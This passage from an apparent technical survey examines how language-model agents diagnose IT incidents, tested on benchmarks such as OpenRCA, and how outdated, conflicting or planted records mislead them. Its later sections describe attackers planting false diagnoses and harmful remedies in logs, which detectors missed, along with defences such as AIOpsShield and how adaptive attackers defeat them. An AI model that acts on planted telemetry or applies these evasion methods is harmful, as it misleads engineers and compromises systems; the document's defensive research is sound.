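| 14:05:07 | checkout | Log template | "timeout calling payment-gw", 40,000 times |

The join leaves out the old certificate ticket because the ticket falls outside the window. But the join would return a harmless change, such as a new logo on the checkout page at 13:40, so its results are only possible causes. The pool warning connects the change to the timeouts.

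Clock errors can still affect the result when every system uses UTC. If the change tool's clock ran four minutes fast, it would record the change at 14:06 and the query would miss it. It's safer to extend the window for changes a few minutes past the alert and to treat the order of events that are close in time as uncertain.

### OpenRCA and its scores

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether models can combine these sources. It has 335 failures and more than 68 GB of logs, metrics and traces from a telecoms database, a bank and an online market. Xu and colleagues started with 1,753 records from public competitions and kept 412 to balance the three systems. Three engineers then removed 77 of these because the telemetry was missing, showed no cause or contradicted the label.

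Each question gives a 30-minute window and asks for one or more of these: the component that failed, the time the fault began and the reason. The prompt lists the possible components and reasons. The time must be right to within a minute, and an answer scores a point only if every part the question asked for is right. For the shop, a full answer would be payment-gw, 14:02 and a reduced connection pool. A model that gave 14:05, when the symptoms were obvious, would score zero, though its answer would be almost as useful to an engineer.

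In the first tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 3.9% of the cases when given an even sample of the telemetry and 5.4% when engineers had picked out the useful metrics. The best result was 11.3%, which it reached with RCA-agent, in which one model plans the investigation and another writes Python to carry it out. Xu and colleagues broke down the results of three models by difficulty, and none of the three solved a question that asked for all three items.

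Scores have since risen a lot. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5, working through Codex, scored 44.9%, and averaged 58.0% across the three systems when it could also use lessons from earlier incidents. These figures are rough because the test covered only the most recent fifth of the failures. The telecoms score of 72.7%, for example, probably means 8 incidents out of 11.

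Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* argues that the telemetry can't support the labelled root cause in three of the bank's cases. In one, the label is high memory use on a database server from 14:57, but memory use was about 98% before, during and after that time. In another, 13 components behaved abnormally, and many had more anomalies than the labelled one. In the third, two servers showed nearly identical patterns, but only one is labelled as the root cause.

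Traversal sells a competing diagnosis tool and helped build a rival benchmark, *ORCA-Bench*, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with OpenRCA. Three cases out of 335 are also weak evidence of how common the problem is. But Bi and colleagues, who are academics, found a similar problem when they screened 542 failures from eight public collections, including OpenRCA. They rejected 56 because neither a model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault.

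Traversal's other complaint, that OpenRCA contains no deployments or configuration changes, is more important for operators because these often reveal the cause in a real investigation. In this format, the shop's incident would be missing CHG-20817, and a model could at best infer that something was wrong inside payment-gw.

### Programs that extract the evidence

One way to combine the sources is to let fixed programs do all the searching and give the model only what they find. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *EviRCA*, built such a system, which works as follows:

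1. A program computes a baseline for each metric from the whole day and picks a test to suit its curve. A metric that normally sits near zero has to rise by a minimum amount, for example, and one that is always near its maximum gets a flag because it has no room to rise.
2. The program keeps an anomaly only if it lasts for several readings. Other programs look for slow or failed calls in the traces and for bursts of messages in the logs.
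3. For each affected component and type of resource, the program writes an "evidence card" with the start time, the supporting metrics and the possible reasons.
4. It moves each card to the right level. If several pods (the small units in which a cluster runs its software) slow down together on one machine, the card names the machine. If only one slows down, the card names the pod.
5. The model compares the cards, using a few read-only tools to check details, and chooses a component and a reason. The program copies the start time from the card.

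In one telecoms case, the programs reduced half an hour of telemetry to six cards: two databases with brief spikes in connections, two slow pods and two machines with high CPU use. The model ruled out the databases because their spikes had ended by 04:03, and the system as a whole got worse at 04:19. One pod, docker_006, was 3.9 times slower than normal, and its CPU use was high from 04:19. Another pod on the same machine was healthy, which ruled out the machine. The model therefore answered, correctly, that docker_006 had a CPU fault.

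This design solved 43.9% of all 335 OpenRCA failures with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 40.6% with Qwen3.7-Plus. RCA-agent solved about 13% with either model and used 15 to 26 times as many tokens. Removing the step that moves cards to the right level lowered the score on the telecoms system by 37.3 points.

The design's weakness is that the model can't recover anything the programs overlook. In 89.6% of the online market's network faults that the system got wrong, the faulty component appeared nowhere in the evidence. Someone also has to describe each new system by hand, including its file formats, its time units and where its components are placed. In OpenRCA, the bank and the market use seconds for metrics and milliseconds for traces, while the telecoms system uses milliseconds for everything.

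### Models that write their own queries

The opposite design gives the model the raw data and lets it decide what to look for. Besides the single call and Codex, Bi and colleagues tested an agent that writes queries in SQL, the standard database language. In the inventory case it ran 31 steps, which come down to the following:

1. It listed the tables and their columns.
2. It counted failed calls by service and found that cart was failing.
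3. It searched the logs for errors and found 1,291 lines in which inventory had refused cart's connections.
4. It checked inventory's requests per minute and saw them fall to zero.
5. It read inventory's own logs and looked up its place in the system.
6. It named inventory as the cause.

The fourth step is decisive, but a fixed program can easily omit it. mABC, one of the published agents in the comparison, follows the chain of calls from the alert and inspects the calls each service receives. It stopped at cart because a service that receives no calls has no failed calls to inspect.

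Averaged over the three mid-tier models, the SQL agent ranked a true root cause first in 72.8% of the 90 failures, between the single call and Codex. NSigma, which uses no language model, scored 38.9% and beat two of the five published agents. Codex reached 87.0% with a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and still scored 68.9% with the cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, for less than a cent per failure.

### Searches that follow a map of components

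A third design uses the graph of components to decide where the model looks next. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, split the work between a program that moves through the graph and a model that judges one component at a time:

1. The program starts with the components that raised alerts.
2. It gives the model one component's logs, metrics and traces, a list of its neighbours, and what the model has already concluded about them.
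3. The model labels the component as healthy, a symptom, an origin or undecided, and suggests where to look next.
4. If a label changes, the program sends the neighbours back to the model for another look.
5. When no labels are changing, or the budget runs out, the program reports every origin that no other origin explains.

The fourth step lets the model correct an early mistake. In an example from Jha and colleagues, a flash sale sends extra traffic from a website through two services to a database, which runs out of memory. The model first labels the memory error as a root cause. On the second pass, it relabels the error as a symptom because requests to the database are 30% above normal. It does the same for each service back up the chain until only the flash sale is left as the root cause. An operator who acted on the first label would have restarted the database, and its memory would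 have filled again.

Jha and colleagues compared this with a free agent on 35 simulated incidents from ITBench, a benchmark that their employer, IBM, helped to create. With GPT-5.1, the F1 score for naming the right component, based on the majority result of three runs, rose from 8.6 for the free agent to 86.1. With Gemini 3 Flash, it rose only from 74.3 to 92.1. The sevenfold average gain reported in the abstract therefore comes mostly from models that did badly as free agents.

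Most of the improvement came from the orderly search. With GPT-5.1, the system found 82.9% of root causes without the relabelling and 88.6% with it. The program also has to keep track of the search. When Jha and colleagues described the same algorithm in the free agent's prompt and let the model carry it out, the agent found 2.9% of root causes.

A map can also limit a search too much. The first version of GALA, another graph-based system, used statistics to rank suspect components before passing them to a model. On one of OpenRCA's two market deployments, its list included the faulty component in only 14 of 70 cases. The current version, described in *GALA* (2026), also examines a suspect component's neighbours when the evidence is inconclusive.

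### Alarm storms in a telecoms network

Telecoms operators especially need a system map, because a site that loses power can't send an alarm. In *Every Alarm Has a Cause*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) simulated faults on the layouts of real backbone networks and recorded the true cause of every alarm. In their simulation, some alarms never arrive, others repeat, and each device's clock is wrong by a different amount, so the order of the alarms doesn't match the order of events.

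The table gives the share of incidents in which each method's first answer was right. The model is Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Method | All 200 incidents | 12 site power losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the device with the earliest critical alarm | 65.0% | 0% |
| Model, given the alarms and nearby links | 60.0% | 0% |
| Model, also able to query the network map | 62.5% | 0% |
| Search of the map, using alarm times | 57.5% | 83.3% |
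| Search of the map, ignoring times | 50.5% | 100% |

A one-line rule did as well as a language model. The margin of error is about 7 points, so the top three rows are effectively tied. The rule benefits from the simulation, which marks the true cause as critical more reliably than a real network might. Picking the earliest alarm of any severity scored only 42.5%.

The methods differ much more clearly on the power losses. Every alarm in these cases comes from a device that still works, so choosing among the devices with alarms can't give the right answer. The two map searches work outwards from those devices and treat a site where everything has gone quiet as a possible cause. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru ran these searches on a graph database they make themselves, but they note that any system that can follow the links could do the same.

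The model could also have followed the links, but it used its queries mostly for other things. In an earlier run on 40 incidents, 101 of its 263 queries asked for change records and 66 asked about the map. Giving a model a map therefore doesn't guarantee that it will follow the links, which fits Jha and colleagues' finding that a program should control the route. The zero may be partly due to the set-up, though, because the prompt for the model without queries listed candidates to choose from.

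In the shop, the equivalent would be a payment-gw server that loses power. Its logs would stop, and all the errors would come from checkout.

### Why the scores disagree

Wang and colleagues conclude that models don't need to explore raw telemetry freely, while Bi and colleagues conclude that free exploration works best. Their scores aren't comparable because the two groups measured different things.

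| Design | Test | Score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs extract the evidence (Wang and colleagues) | 335 OpenRCA failures, every requested item right | 41–44% | RCA-agent, 13% |
| Model writes its own code (Bi and colleagues) | 90 failures from eight collections, component only | 77% | Five published agents, 16–53% |
| Map guides the search (Jha and colleagues) | 35 ITBench incidents, component only, F1 over three runs | 79–92 | Free agent, 6–74 |

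The two conclusions also conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues' example of free exploration is RCA-agent, whose planner is instructed to read metrics, then traces, then logs, and has no direct access to the data. Bi and colleagues count RCA-agent among the restricted designs, and they beat it too. They left EviRCA out of their comparison because it needs a description written by hand for each system, so nobody has tested it against Codex on the same cases.

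The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison between Codex and Bi and colleagues' own single-call method, in which a program selects the evidence and the model only reasons about it. Codex scored 10 points higher with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but only 4.5 points higher with GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model.

The model seems to matter more. On OpenRCA, Huang and colleagues measured 44.9% for Codex with GPT-5.5 and 20.2% with DeepSeek-V4, while Wang and colleagues' fixed programs reached 43.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The test cases differed, but these results and those of Jha and colleagues suggest that structure helps most when the model is weak at investigating on its own. Operators with a current frontier model can probably start with an agent that investigates freely, and those limited to a small or local model have more to gain from extraction programs or a system map.

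Averages also hide differences between systems. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) audited three public benchmarks and warned engineers not to treat the overall winner as a recommendation for their own system. In Wang and colleagues' results, for instance, the same programs and model solved 62.7% of the failures in the telecoms system but 29.7% of those in the market system.

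Leaks can inflate any of these scores. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026) warns that an agent can look accurate because it exploits identifiers that exist only in the benchmark, or because a fallback rule answers when the agent can't. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found a leak in their own data. One text field in every alarm gave the alarm's role in the fault, and a rule that read only that field was right 70% of the time.

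### Missing knowledge or missing method

A model that has the evidence but still gets the cause wrong may lack a good method of investigation or information about what the readings mean on that system. Most studies change both at once. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) separated them by computing the unusual readings once and giving GPT-5.2 the same evidence in every condition.

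The method required the model to list the anomalies, group them by component and time, analyse each group, select the cause and then review its choice. When selecting the cause, the model had to favour the earliest anomaly.

The knowledge was a set of rules about which readings indicate which fault. Gopal and Krishnan gave a model failures from one deployment of OpenRCA's online market, along with the correct answers. The model reasoned backwards from each answer to the evidence, compared that reasoning with the original, and wrote rules that would have helped. The program discarded any rule that didn't cite a specific reading, log or trace. A model that had seen only the names of the faults and metrics wrote a control set of rules.

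They tested the rules on 78 cases from the market's other deployment. The table gives the percentage with every requested item right.

| Rules | With the procedure | Without the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.10 | 28.21 |
| Control, from names alone | 19.23 | not tested |
| Written by hand with an AI assistant | 24.36 | not tested |
| Mined from past failures | 35.90 | 42.31 |

The mined rules more than doubled the score, and this gain is statistically reliable after allowing for the number of comparisons. Their leads over the handwritten rules and the control rules are not, so it's uncertain how much the mining itself added. The control rules, which draw on general knowledge of faults, were worse at picking metrics that respond to faults on this system. In 53 of 180 citations they relied on a metric that never produced an unusual reading in this data, compared with 1 of 168 for the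 mined rules.

Scores were higher without the procedure in all three comparisons, including one on the first deployment, though none of these gains is statistically reliable on its own. The instruction to favour the earliest anomaly seems to have caused most of the harm. Deleting only that instruction raised the score from 14.10 to 24.36 and cut the typical error in the start time from 700 seconds to 34. Gopal and Krishnan suspect that readings at the start of a window were often left over from the previous fault, so the earliest anomaly belonged to a different incident.

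A diagnostic procedure can give the wrong answer when an incident doesn't fit its assumptions. The rule "earliest first" would find the cause in the shop example, where the change came before everything else. But if a nightly backup had pushed up disk use at 13:50, the same rule would pick out the backup instead.

Instructions about method may still help. Of the 158 mined rules, 37 are about method, covering start times or how to choose between suspects. Jha and colleagues' program also imposes a strict order, but it controls which component the model examines next and leaves the judgement to the model, whereas Gopal and Krishnan's procedure told the model how to judge.

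Other results point to missing knowledge. Gopal and Krishnan report that RCAFlow, an agent that turns troubleshooting documents into workflows, solved 47.1% of OpenRCA's telecoms failures with its file of fault rules and 15.7% without it. Huang and colleagues averaged the scores of four models over OpenRCA and a second benchmark. Retrieving three successful investigations of similar incidents raised a general agent's score only from 36.1% to 38.4%. Their own system distils past investigations into short rules, workflows and tools, and keeps only those that pass a test. It scored 41.4% before it had learned anything and 59.0% afterwards.

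The next step for a team that already retrieves old tickets may therefore be to turn closed incidents into rules. One rule for the shop could read: "If payment-gw is slow, its database is fast and all its connections are in use, requests are waiting for a connection. Check for recent changes to the pool size." Such rules need incidents with confirmed causes, and there is limited evidence that they work on other systems. Gopal and Krishnan's two deployments had the same layout and types of fault, so their result supports reusing rules on a similar system but provides little evidence about how they would work on an unfamiliar one.

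## Records that are outdated, contradictory or planted

An answer supported by its sources repeats their errors. While the shop's runbook is out of date, a better search or a stronger model may only make the engineer more likely to receive the harmful instruction to restart payment-gw.

A record may be outdated, like the runbook. It may contradict another record or what the model learned in training. Or an attacker may have written it to mislead. These problems need different remedies. Checking dates helps to expose outdated records but not planted ones, which are usually new. Counting the records that agree helps only if they come from separate sources.

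### Old versions of a fact

Suppose the shop's runbook was right when an engineer wrote it, because payment-gw had a bug that left connections open and a restart freed them. A release in March 2026 fixed the bug, but nobody changed the runbook, so a search still ranks it as highly as before.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how outdated text affects a model's answers. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, found sentences where a fact had changed, and had a language model turn each change into a question with a current answer and an outdated one. In the tests, they labelled every passage with the date of its last edit. The prompt included the current date and an instruction to prefer the newest information.

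The table compares two sets of four passages. The first set has the passage with the current answer and three distractors. In the second, the outdated version of that passage replaces one distractor. The remaining answers were "don't know" or similar.

| Model | Right answers, without → with the outdated version | Wrong answers, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% → 81% | 5% → 15% |
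| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% → 69% | 5% → 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% → 54% | 4% → 20% |

One outdated passage made wrong answers three to five times as common, even though its date was shown. The models tested were from 2024, and the largest was affected least, so current models probably do better. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on date labels alone. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test the same passages without dates, so we can't tell how much the labels helped.

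The order of the passages also affected accuracy, and the better order depended on the model. With the outdated version included, Llama-3.1-70B was right 88% of the time with the newest passage first and 74% with it last. Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time with the newest passage first and 62% with it last. Operators therefore have to test the order on their own model.

The models did worst when the search returned only the outdated version. They often gave a confident wrong answer in that case, but tended to reply that they didn't know when the search returned neither version. For the shop, finding only the old runbook could be worse than finding no runbook.

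A search engine can also lower the scores of old records. A common way is to multiply each score by a weight that depends on the record's age *a*:

$$w=e^{-a^2/(2s^2)}$$

The operator chooses *s*, which sets how fast the weight falls. If *s* is 90 days, a month-old record keeps 95% of its score and a year-old record keeps 0.03%. Ouyang and colleagues used a similar weight. With it, an outdated version appeared in the first five results for 50% of questions, down from 88%, but the current version also appeared less often, for 70% of questions, down from 87%.

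That loss is large because a record's age is a poor guide to whether it is still true. The shop's map of its services may be two years old and still accurate, while the pool setting of 200 went out of date at 14:02 today.

### Validity dates, versions and retirement

Storing the period in which a record applies is more precise than storing its age. The table gives an example for the shop, with invented dates and version numbers.

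| Record | Valid from | Valid until | Versions of payment-gw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool size is 200 | 10 March 2025 | 12 November 2026, 14:02 | All |
| Pool size is 20 | 12 November 2026, 14:02 | | All |
| "Timeouts: restart payment-gw" | 4 November 2025 | 18 March 2026 | Before 4.2 |

A search for instructions can then exclude all expired records. A search for causes should keep recently expired ones, because the old pool size is half of the evidence in this incident. HoH's questions are all about what is true now, but a diagnosis also depends on what was true an hour ago. Operators should therefore mark old records as expired instead of deleting them.

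In version-aware retrieval, the program looks up which version of payment-gw is running and uses the last column to return only the instructions that cover it. Choosing instructions by date doesn't work during a gradual release, when half the servers may run version 4.1 and half 4.2, because each half needs different instructions.

Getting someone to fill in the end date is the hard part, because engineers rarely go back to a runbook after fixing the problem it describes. Whenever a release or a change record affects payment-gw, a program can find every runbook that names the service and ask each runbook's owner to confirm or retire it. Until the owner replies, the program can add a header such as "not confirmed since version 4.2", which is more informative to a model than "last edited November 2025". These rules seem sensible, but it is still a guess that they would help with runbooks, because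 HoH tested only date labels and date weighting.

### Records that contradict each other

Two records can disagree for different reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses a classification by Cattan and colleagues (2025), which includes the three reasons below. The examples and responses apply to the shop.

| Reason | Example | Response |
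|---|---|---|
| Both records are right, about different things | The pool size is 20 in one data centre and 200 in another | Give both, or ask which data centre the engineer means |
| One record is outdated | An internal page gives 200, and the change record gives 20 | Give the current value and its date |
| One record is false | A new ticket blames an expired certificate, but the certificate is valid | Reject the claim and say why |

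Models have difficulty handling these cases together. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions about names shared by several people or things. One question is when Michael Jordan was born. The correct response gives 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, and leaves out 1998, which comes from a document the researchers altered. Each question comes with an average of 5.5 documents, of which 1.7 are false or irrelevant. A response is counted as correct only if it includes every correct answer and no false one.

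Their method, MADAM-RAG, makes copies of a model debate the documents:

1. Each document goes to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a joint answer with its reasons.
3. Each of the other copies reads the joint answer and either keeps or changes its own.
4. The debate ends when no copy changes its answer, or after three rounds.

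The table compares this with putting all the documents into one prompt. FaithEval is an older test in which the documents conflict but only one answer is right. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, debate | FaithEval, one prompt | FaithEval, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6 | 34.4 | 27.3 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.6 | 26.4 | 38.5 | 57.7 |
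| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0 | 28.0 | 21.0 | 38.5 |

Debate added 16 to 19 points when the task was to find the one right answer, but only 2 to 6 when the model also had to keep several right answers. With 500 questions, the 1.8-point gain for Llama could be chance. Debate also takes more compute, since three rounds with eight documents require 27 model calls instead of one.

A model's accuracy can depend on how many documents support each answer. Wang, Prasad and colleagues took questions with two right answers and added documents that supported only one of them. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama's score fell by up to 8%, apparently because it dropped the answer with less support. The score fell by 46% when they added up to three documents promoting the same false answer. Debate reduced but didn't eliminate the damage.

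Five old tickets about expired certificates could outweigh the shop's single change record in the same way. Tickets that describe the same past incident, or that staff copied from one another, should count as one source. Debate might not help much here, because a copy of the model given only the change record would have nothing to link that record to timeouts.

Operators can also check the live system, an option these tests don't include. If two records give different pool sizes, one query to payment-gw shows the current value, so it makes sense for a model to run that query before choosing between the records. The model should present both values when both are in use, and ask the engineer when the question is unclear. If no available check can settle the matter, the model should report the disagreement in its answer.

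### Records that contradict the model's memory

A record can also contradict a model's general knowledge from training. For instance, a record may say that a restart enlarged a connection pool, which conflicts with the general knowledge that restarts don't do this. The engineer would want to hear about the conflict, even if the model can't determine which is right.

When a document contradicts a model's own knowledge, the answer often doesn't mention the conflict. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They selected 86 questions on health, economics and psychology that all five models could reliably answer unaided, and had a language model write documents arguing for a wrong answer to each. They then asked the questions again with these documents, and added questions from two older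 collections. Only about a third of the answers mentioned the conflict. On the 86 new questions, the models adopted the document's answer most of the time.

Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their answers. When the answer omits it, a user who sees only the answer would not learn that the model had detected a problem. An operator with access to the reasoning could search it for signs of a conflict.

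Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from one of the false documents. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Users need more help with the plausible ones, since they can spot an absurd claim themselves. Restarting a service is a very plausible remedy, so a model may well pass on the shop's runbook without comment. The experiment gave the models no standing instructions, though. Telling a model to report any conflict with its own knowledge is easy and might help.

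In that experiment, the model was always right and the document always wrong. In operations, the reverse is often true. For example, a model may have learned the default pool size from public documentation, while the shop's record gives the size actually in use. Neither always trusting the record nor always trusting the model's memory works in both situations.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) kept each question fixed and changed only the evidence, which could be right, missing, wrong or mixed. One of the methods it tested, AdaCAD, adjusts the model's word probabilities in favour of the retrieved text. On questions the model could answer unaided, AdaCAD answered wrongly 70% of the time when the context was wrong, compared with 20% for a model that simply read the context. Methods that favour the model's memory lose information when the context is right.

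The alternative is to estimate how reliable each side is. Suppose a record is right with probability *r* and the model's memory with probability *m*, their errors are independent, and exactly one of them is right. Then

$$P(\text{record right})=\frac{r(1-m)}{r(1-m)+m(1-r)}$$

Suppose the model's general knowledge is right 70% of the time, change records 98% of the time, and year-old runbooks half the time. If the model contradicts a change record, the probability that the record is right is 0.95, compared with 0.30 for a year-old runbook. These reliabilities are invented, but a team could estimate real ones from closed incidents by counting how often each kind of record turned out to be correct.

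### Checking one signal against another

Metrics, traces and logs describe the same events in different ways, so a program can use each to check the others. It sets a threshold for each signal and accepts a claim only if enough signals pass. For the claim that payment-gw is slow, all three pass because the latency metric is 4,000 ms instead of 180 ms, the trace includes a call that took 3,987 ms, and the logs contain 40,000 timeouts.

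The claim about the certificate fails this check. If checkout had rejected an expired certificate, its requests would never have reached payment-gw, but the traces show that they spent 3,600 ms inside it.

Requiring agreement reduces errors only if the signals fail independently. If each of three signals has a 10% chance of wrongly supporting a false claim, the chance that at least two of them do is

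$$3\times 0.1^2\times 0.9+0.1^3=0.028.$$

But if one program on the checkout server collects all three signals, the chance of error is back at 10%, because a wrong clock would make all three wrong in the same way and they would still agree. One reading from checkout and one from payment-gw are therefore better evidence than three from checkout.

Bilal and colleagues list compromised operational evidence as a separate threat from malicious prompts and agents with too much authority. Cross-checking gives only partial protection against it. An attacker who sends thousands of bad requests causes real errors, which will appear in the metrics, traces and logs. This agreement is evidence only that the errors happened, so the program can still accept a false explanation of them unless it checks the explanation separately.

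### How outsiders can write into logs

Anyone who can use the shop's website can put text into its logs. When a customer tries to log in with an unknown name, the log records that name. Requests also carry the address of the page, a description of the browser and other values that the sender chooses. Systems log these values because engineers sometimes need them, for example to see which product number caused an error.

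Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) also point out in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that cloud logs mix fields the provider determines, such as the identity behind a request, with fields the client supplies, such as file names. The provider records both faithfully, so a model reading the log receives text a stranger may have written alongside facts the provider established.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested whether an attacker could steer incident-diagnosis agents by planting text in telemetry. The attacker had no account or inside knowledge and could only send requests to the system's public pages. These requests caused errors and left text in the telemetry that gave a false explanation and a harmful remedy.

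Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials on three demonstration systems: a social network, a web shop and a hotel-booking service. They used two agent designs with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker's remedy was to add an untrusted software source, go back to a version with known security holes, or weaken a security setting. The agents recommended it in about 90% of trials. GPT-4.1 was somewhat more resistant than GPT-4o, but even with the better agent design it recommended the attacker's remedy in 82% of trials.

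These systems had no faults apart from the errors the attacker caused, so the agent had no real fault to weigh against the false explanation. An agent might be harder to mislead during a genuine outage, but the attacker needs to succeed only once.

The planted text worked because it looked like a diagnosis. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced it with ordinary injected commands, which tell a model to ignore its instructions, none succeeded, and the agent identified about half of them as malicious. Commercial and academic detectors scan mainly for such commands. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 detected none of the false diagnoses, and DataSentinel, a research tool, detected 15%.

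The agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the web server. An engineer who has to approve the remedy would see accurate private information next to a false cause, which makes human approval a weaker safeguard than it seems.

### Tags, filters and fixed outputs

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) compared several simple defences for assistants used by security teams. GPT-4o-mini had to label log entries as harmless or malicious, summarise them, or recommend a response. The logs were synthetic, and the malicious entries contained one of four kinds of planted text. An attack succeeded if it made the model hide or play down the intrusion. The last column gives the highest success rate across all combinations of planted text and task.

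| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Responses | Average | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 27% | 96% |
| Tags that mark log fields as untrusted | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17% | 75% |
| Tags and a keyword filter | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13% | 35% |
| Tags and a fixed choice of outputs | 12% | 16% | 8% | 12% | 38% |

The averages understate the risk because two of the four kinds of text rarely or never worked, and a real attacker would choose one that works. Direct commands had no effect on the labels. With no defence, text written as if it came from an administrator caused 68% of malicious entries to be labelled harmless. Text that imitated the log's structure caused most of the damage to summaries.

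A model restricted to fixed outputs still reads the planted text before it chooses one. False claims of authority succeeded in 33% of the labelling cases with fixed outputs and 15% with tags alone. Summarising was the most vulnerable task because a model can leave out an attack without stating anything false. A monitor that searches only for the word "harmless" would miss nearly all of these cases.

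Many defences for agents rely on separating data from instructions, as tags do. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that this isn't enough, because some data is trustworthy and some isn't. In a log entry, for example, the time comes from the system and the username from a visitor, and a model may confuse the two even if it never obeys a command in either. Against agents with existing defences, planted commands succeeded in less than 1% of attempts, but planted false data succeeded in up to 50%.

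Splitting the work between two models doesn't solve this either. One model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, and the other uses those values to choose actions without seeing the text. If the text contains a false value, the first model extracts it and the second acts on it.

### Removing what outsiders wrote

Another approach is to remove everything that an outsider could have written, without trying to judge whether it is malicious. Pasquini and colleagues built a defence called AIOpsShield that does this in four steps:

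1. Before the agent goes into use, a program sends a harmless marker through every public input of the system.
2. It searches the telemetry for the marker, which shows the fields that outsiders can fill.
3. It writes a template for each kind of entry with such a field.
4. When the agent later reads an entry that matches a template, the program replaces the outsider's text with a label such as "User#12".

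The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 500 errors. Engineers keep access to the original entries. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded.

The defence had little effect on normal diagnosis. When there was no attack, an agent with GPT-4.1 completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. But those runs covered only two types of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a visitor typed. If a customer's unusually long name crashed the checkout, the label would hide the cause.

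Choi and colleagues found a much larger loss of accuracy when they removed punctuation from untrusted fields so that planted text couldn't imitate the structure of a record. The success rate of attacks on records in JSON, a common text format for structured data, fell from between 31% and 43% to at most 3%. But the six models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, lost 10 to 17 points of accuracy on clean records. Their tasks involved emails, comments and files, where the user's text is the content. In telemetry, the user's text is usually incidental, so operators can remove more of it with less harm.

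Tickets are more like the emails, because a customer can file one and replacing the customer's words would leave nothing to read. AIOpsShield doesn't protect against false tickets, altered runbooks or other documents planted in the store, and the RAMDocs results suggest that even a few false documents can do a lot of harm. The shop could exclude customers' descriptions from the search for causes and make a ticket's resolution searchable only after an employee confirms it.

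### Keeping track of who supplied each value

When a system has to keep text written by outsiders, it can at least record where each value came from. Manivannan and Alharthi propose separating the fields that the provider determines from those that the client supplies. A program would shorten the client's text, mark its boundaries and tell the model to treat it as data. It would also group events using only the provider's fields. Their prototype applies only the grouping rule, so they have no results for the rest.

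Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the exact fields that support its judgment whenever it calls an entry harmless. The shop could require the same for diagnoses and have a program reject any supported only by text that a visitor supplied. The program would accept a diagnosis based on the warning about the full connection pool, because payment-gw wrote that warning, but would reject a remedy that appears only inside a username.

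These source labels are harder to keep attached once a model has summarised or combined the records. Choi and colleagues conclude that tracking sources through every step can stop planted data, but only if someone writes detailed rules for which data each action may use. Tracking can also make an agent less useful when it has to interpret large amounts of unstructured text.

Limits on the agent's actions reduce the harm if all of this fails. In *PocketAgents* (2026), a separate program restricts each defensive agent to its own list of permitted actions. An agent that reads logs but can't install software can at worst recommend the attacker's software to someone else. That argument is sound, but the PocketAgents experiments didn't include planted text.

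### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops a known attack may fail once the attacker learns how it works and tries something else. Researchers have tested few of these defences against attackers who adapt in this way.

| Defence | What the attacker could do in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsShield | Repeat the original attack | No success |
| Tags, keyword filter, fixed outputs | Use four prepared kinds of text, without revising them | Best attack succeeded in 35–75% of cases |
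| Random field names | Guess the random part correctly | 0–3% success on JSON records, 60–100% on web pages |
| Cross-checking several kinds of records | Forge records in one channel, knowing how the system works | Precision fell by 8.7 points |

In the random-name defence from Choi and colleagues, a program adds an unpredictable ending to the name of every genuine field and instructs the model to trust only fields with that ending. On JSON records, this hardly affected the accuracy of the GPT and Gemini models but lowered the two Claude models' accuracy by 5 to 7 points. On web pages, the defence depended entirely on keeping the ending secret.

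*HunterAgent* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs break-ins by cross-checking several kinds of records. Its test comes closest to a realistic attack. The attacker knew the system's design and added forged network-connection records equal to 5% of each machine's daily traffic records. The other kinds of records exposed part of the forgery, but an attacker who could forge all of them would presumably do more damage.

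AIOpsShield has the best result so far, but an attacker who adapted to it would look for a field that the setup missed. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage in this search because they can read the source code. That advantage lasts only while the templates match the system. A new release can add log messages, so operators would have to repeat the setup every time they change the software.

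## When the evidence is not enough to answer

The records a search returns may not contain the answer, even when they are all genuine and up to date. The model's best response is then to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying what is missing.

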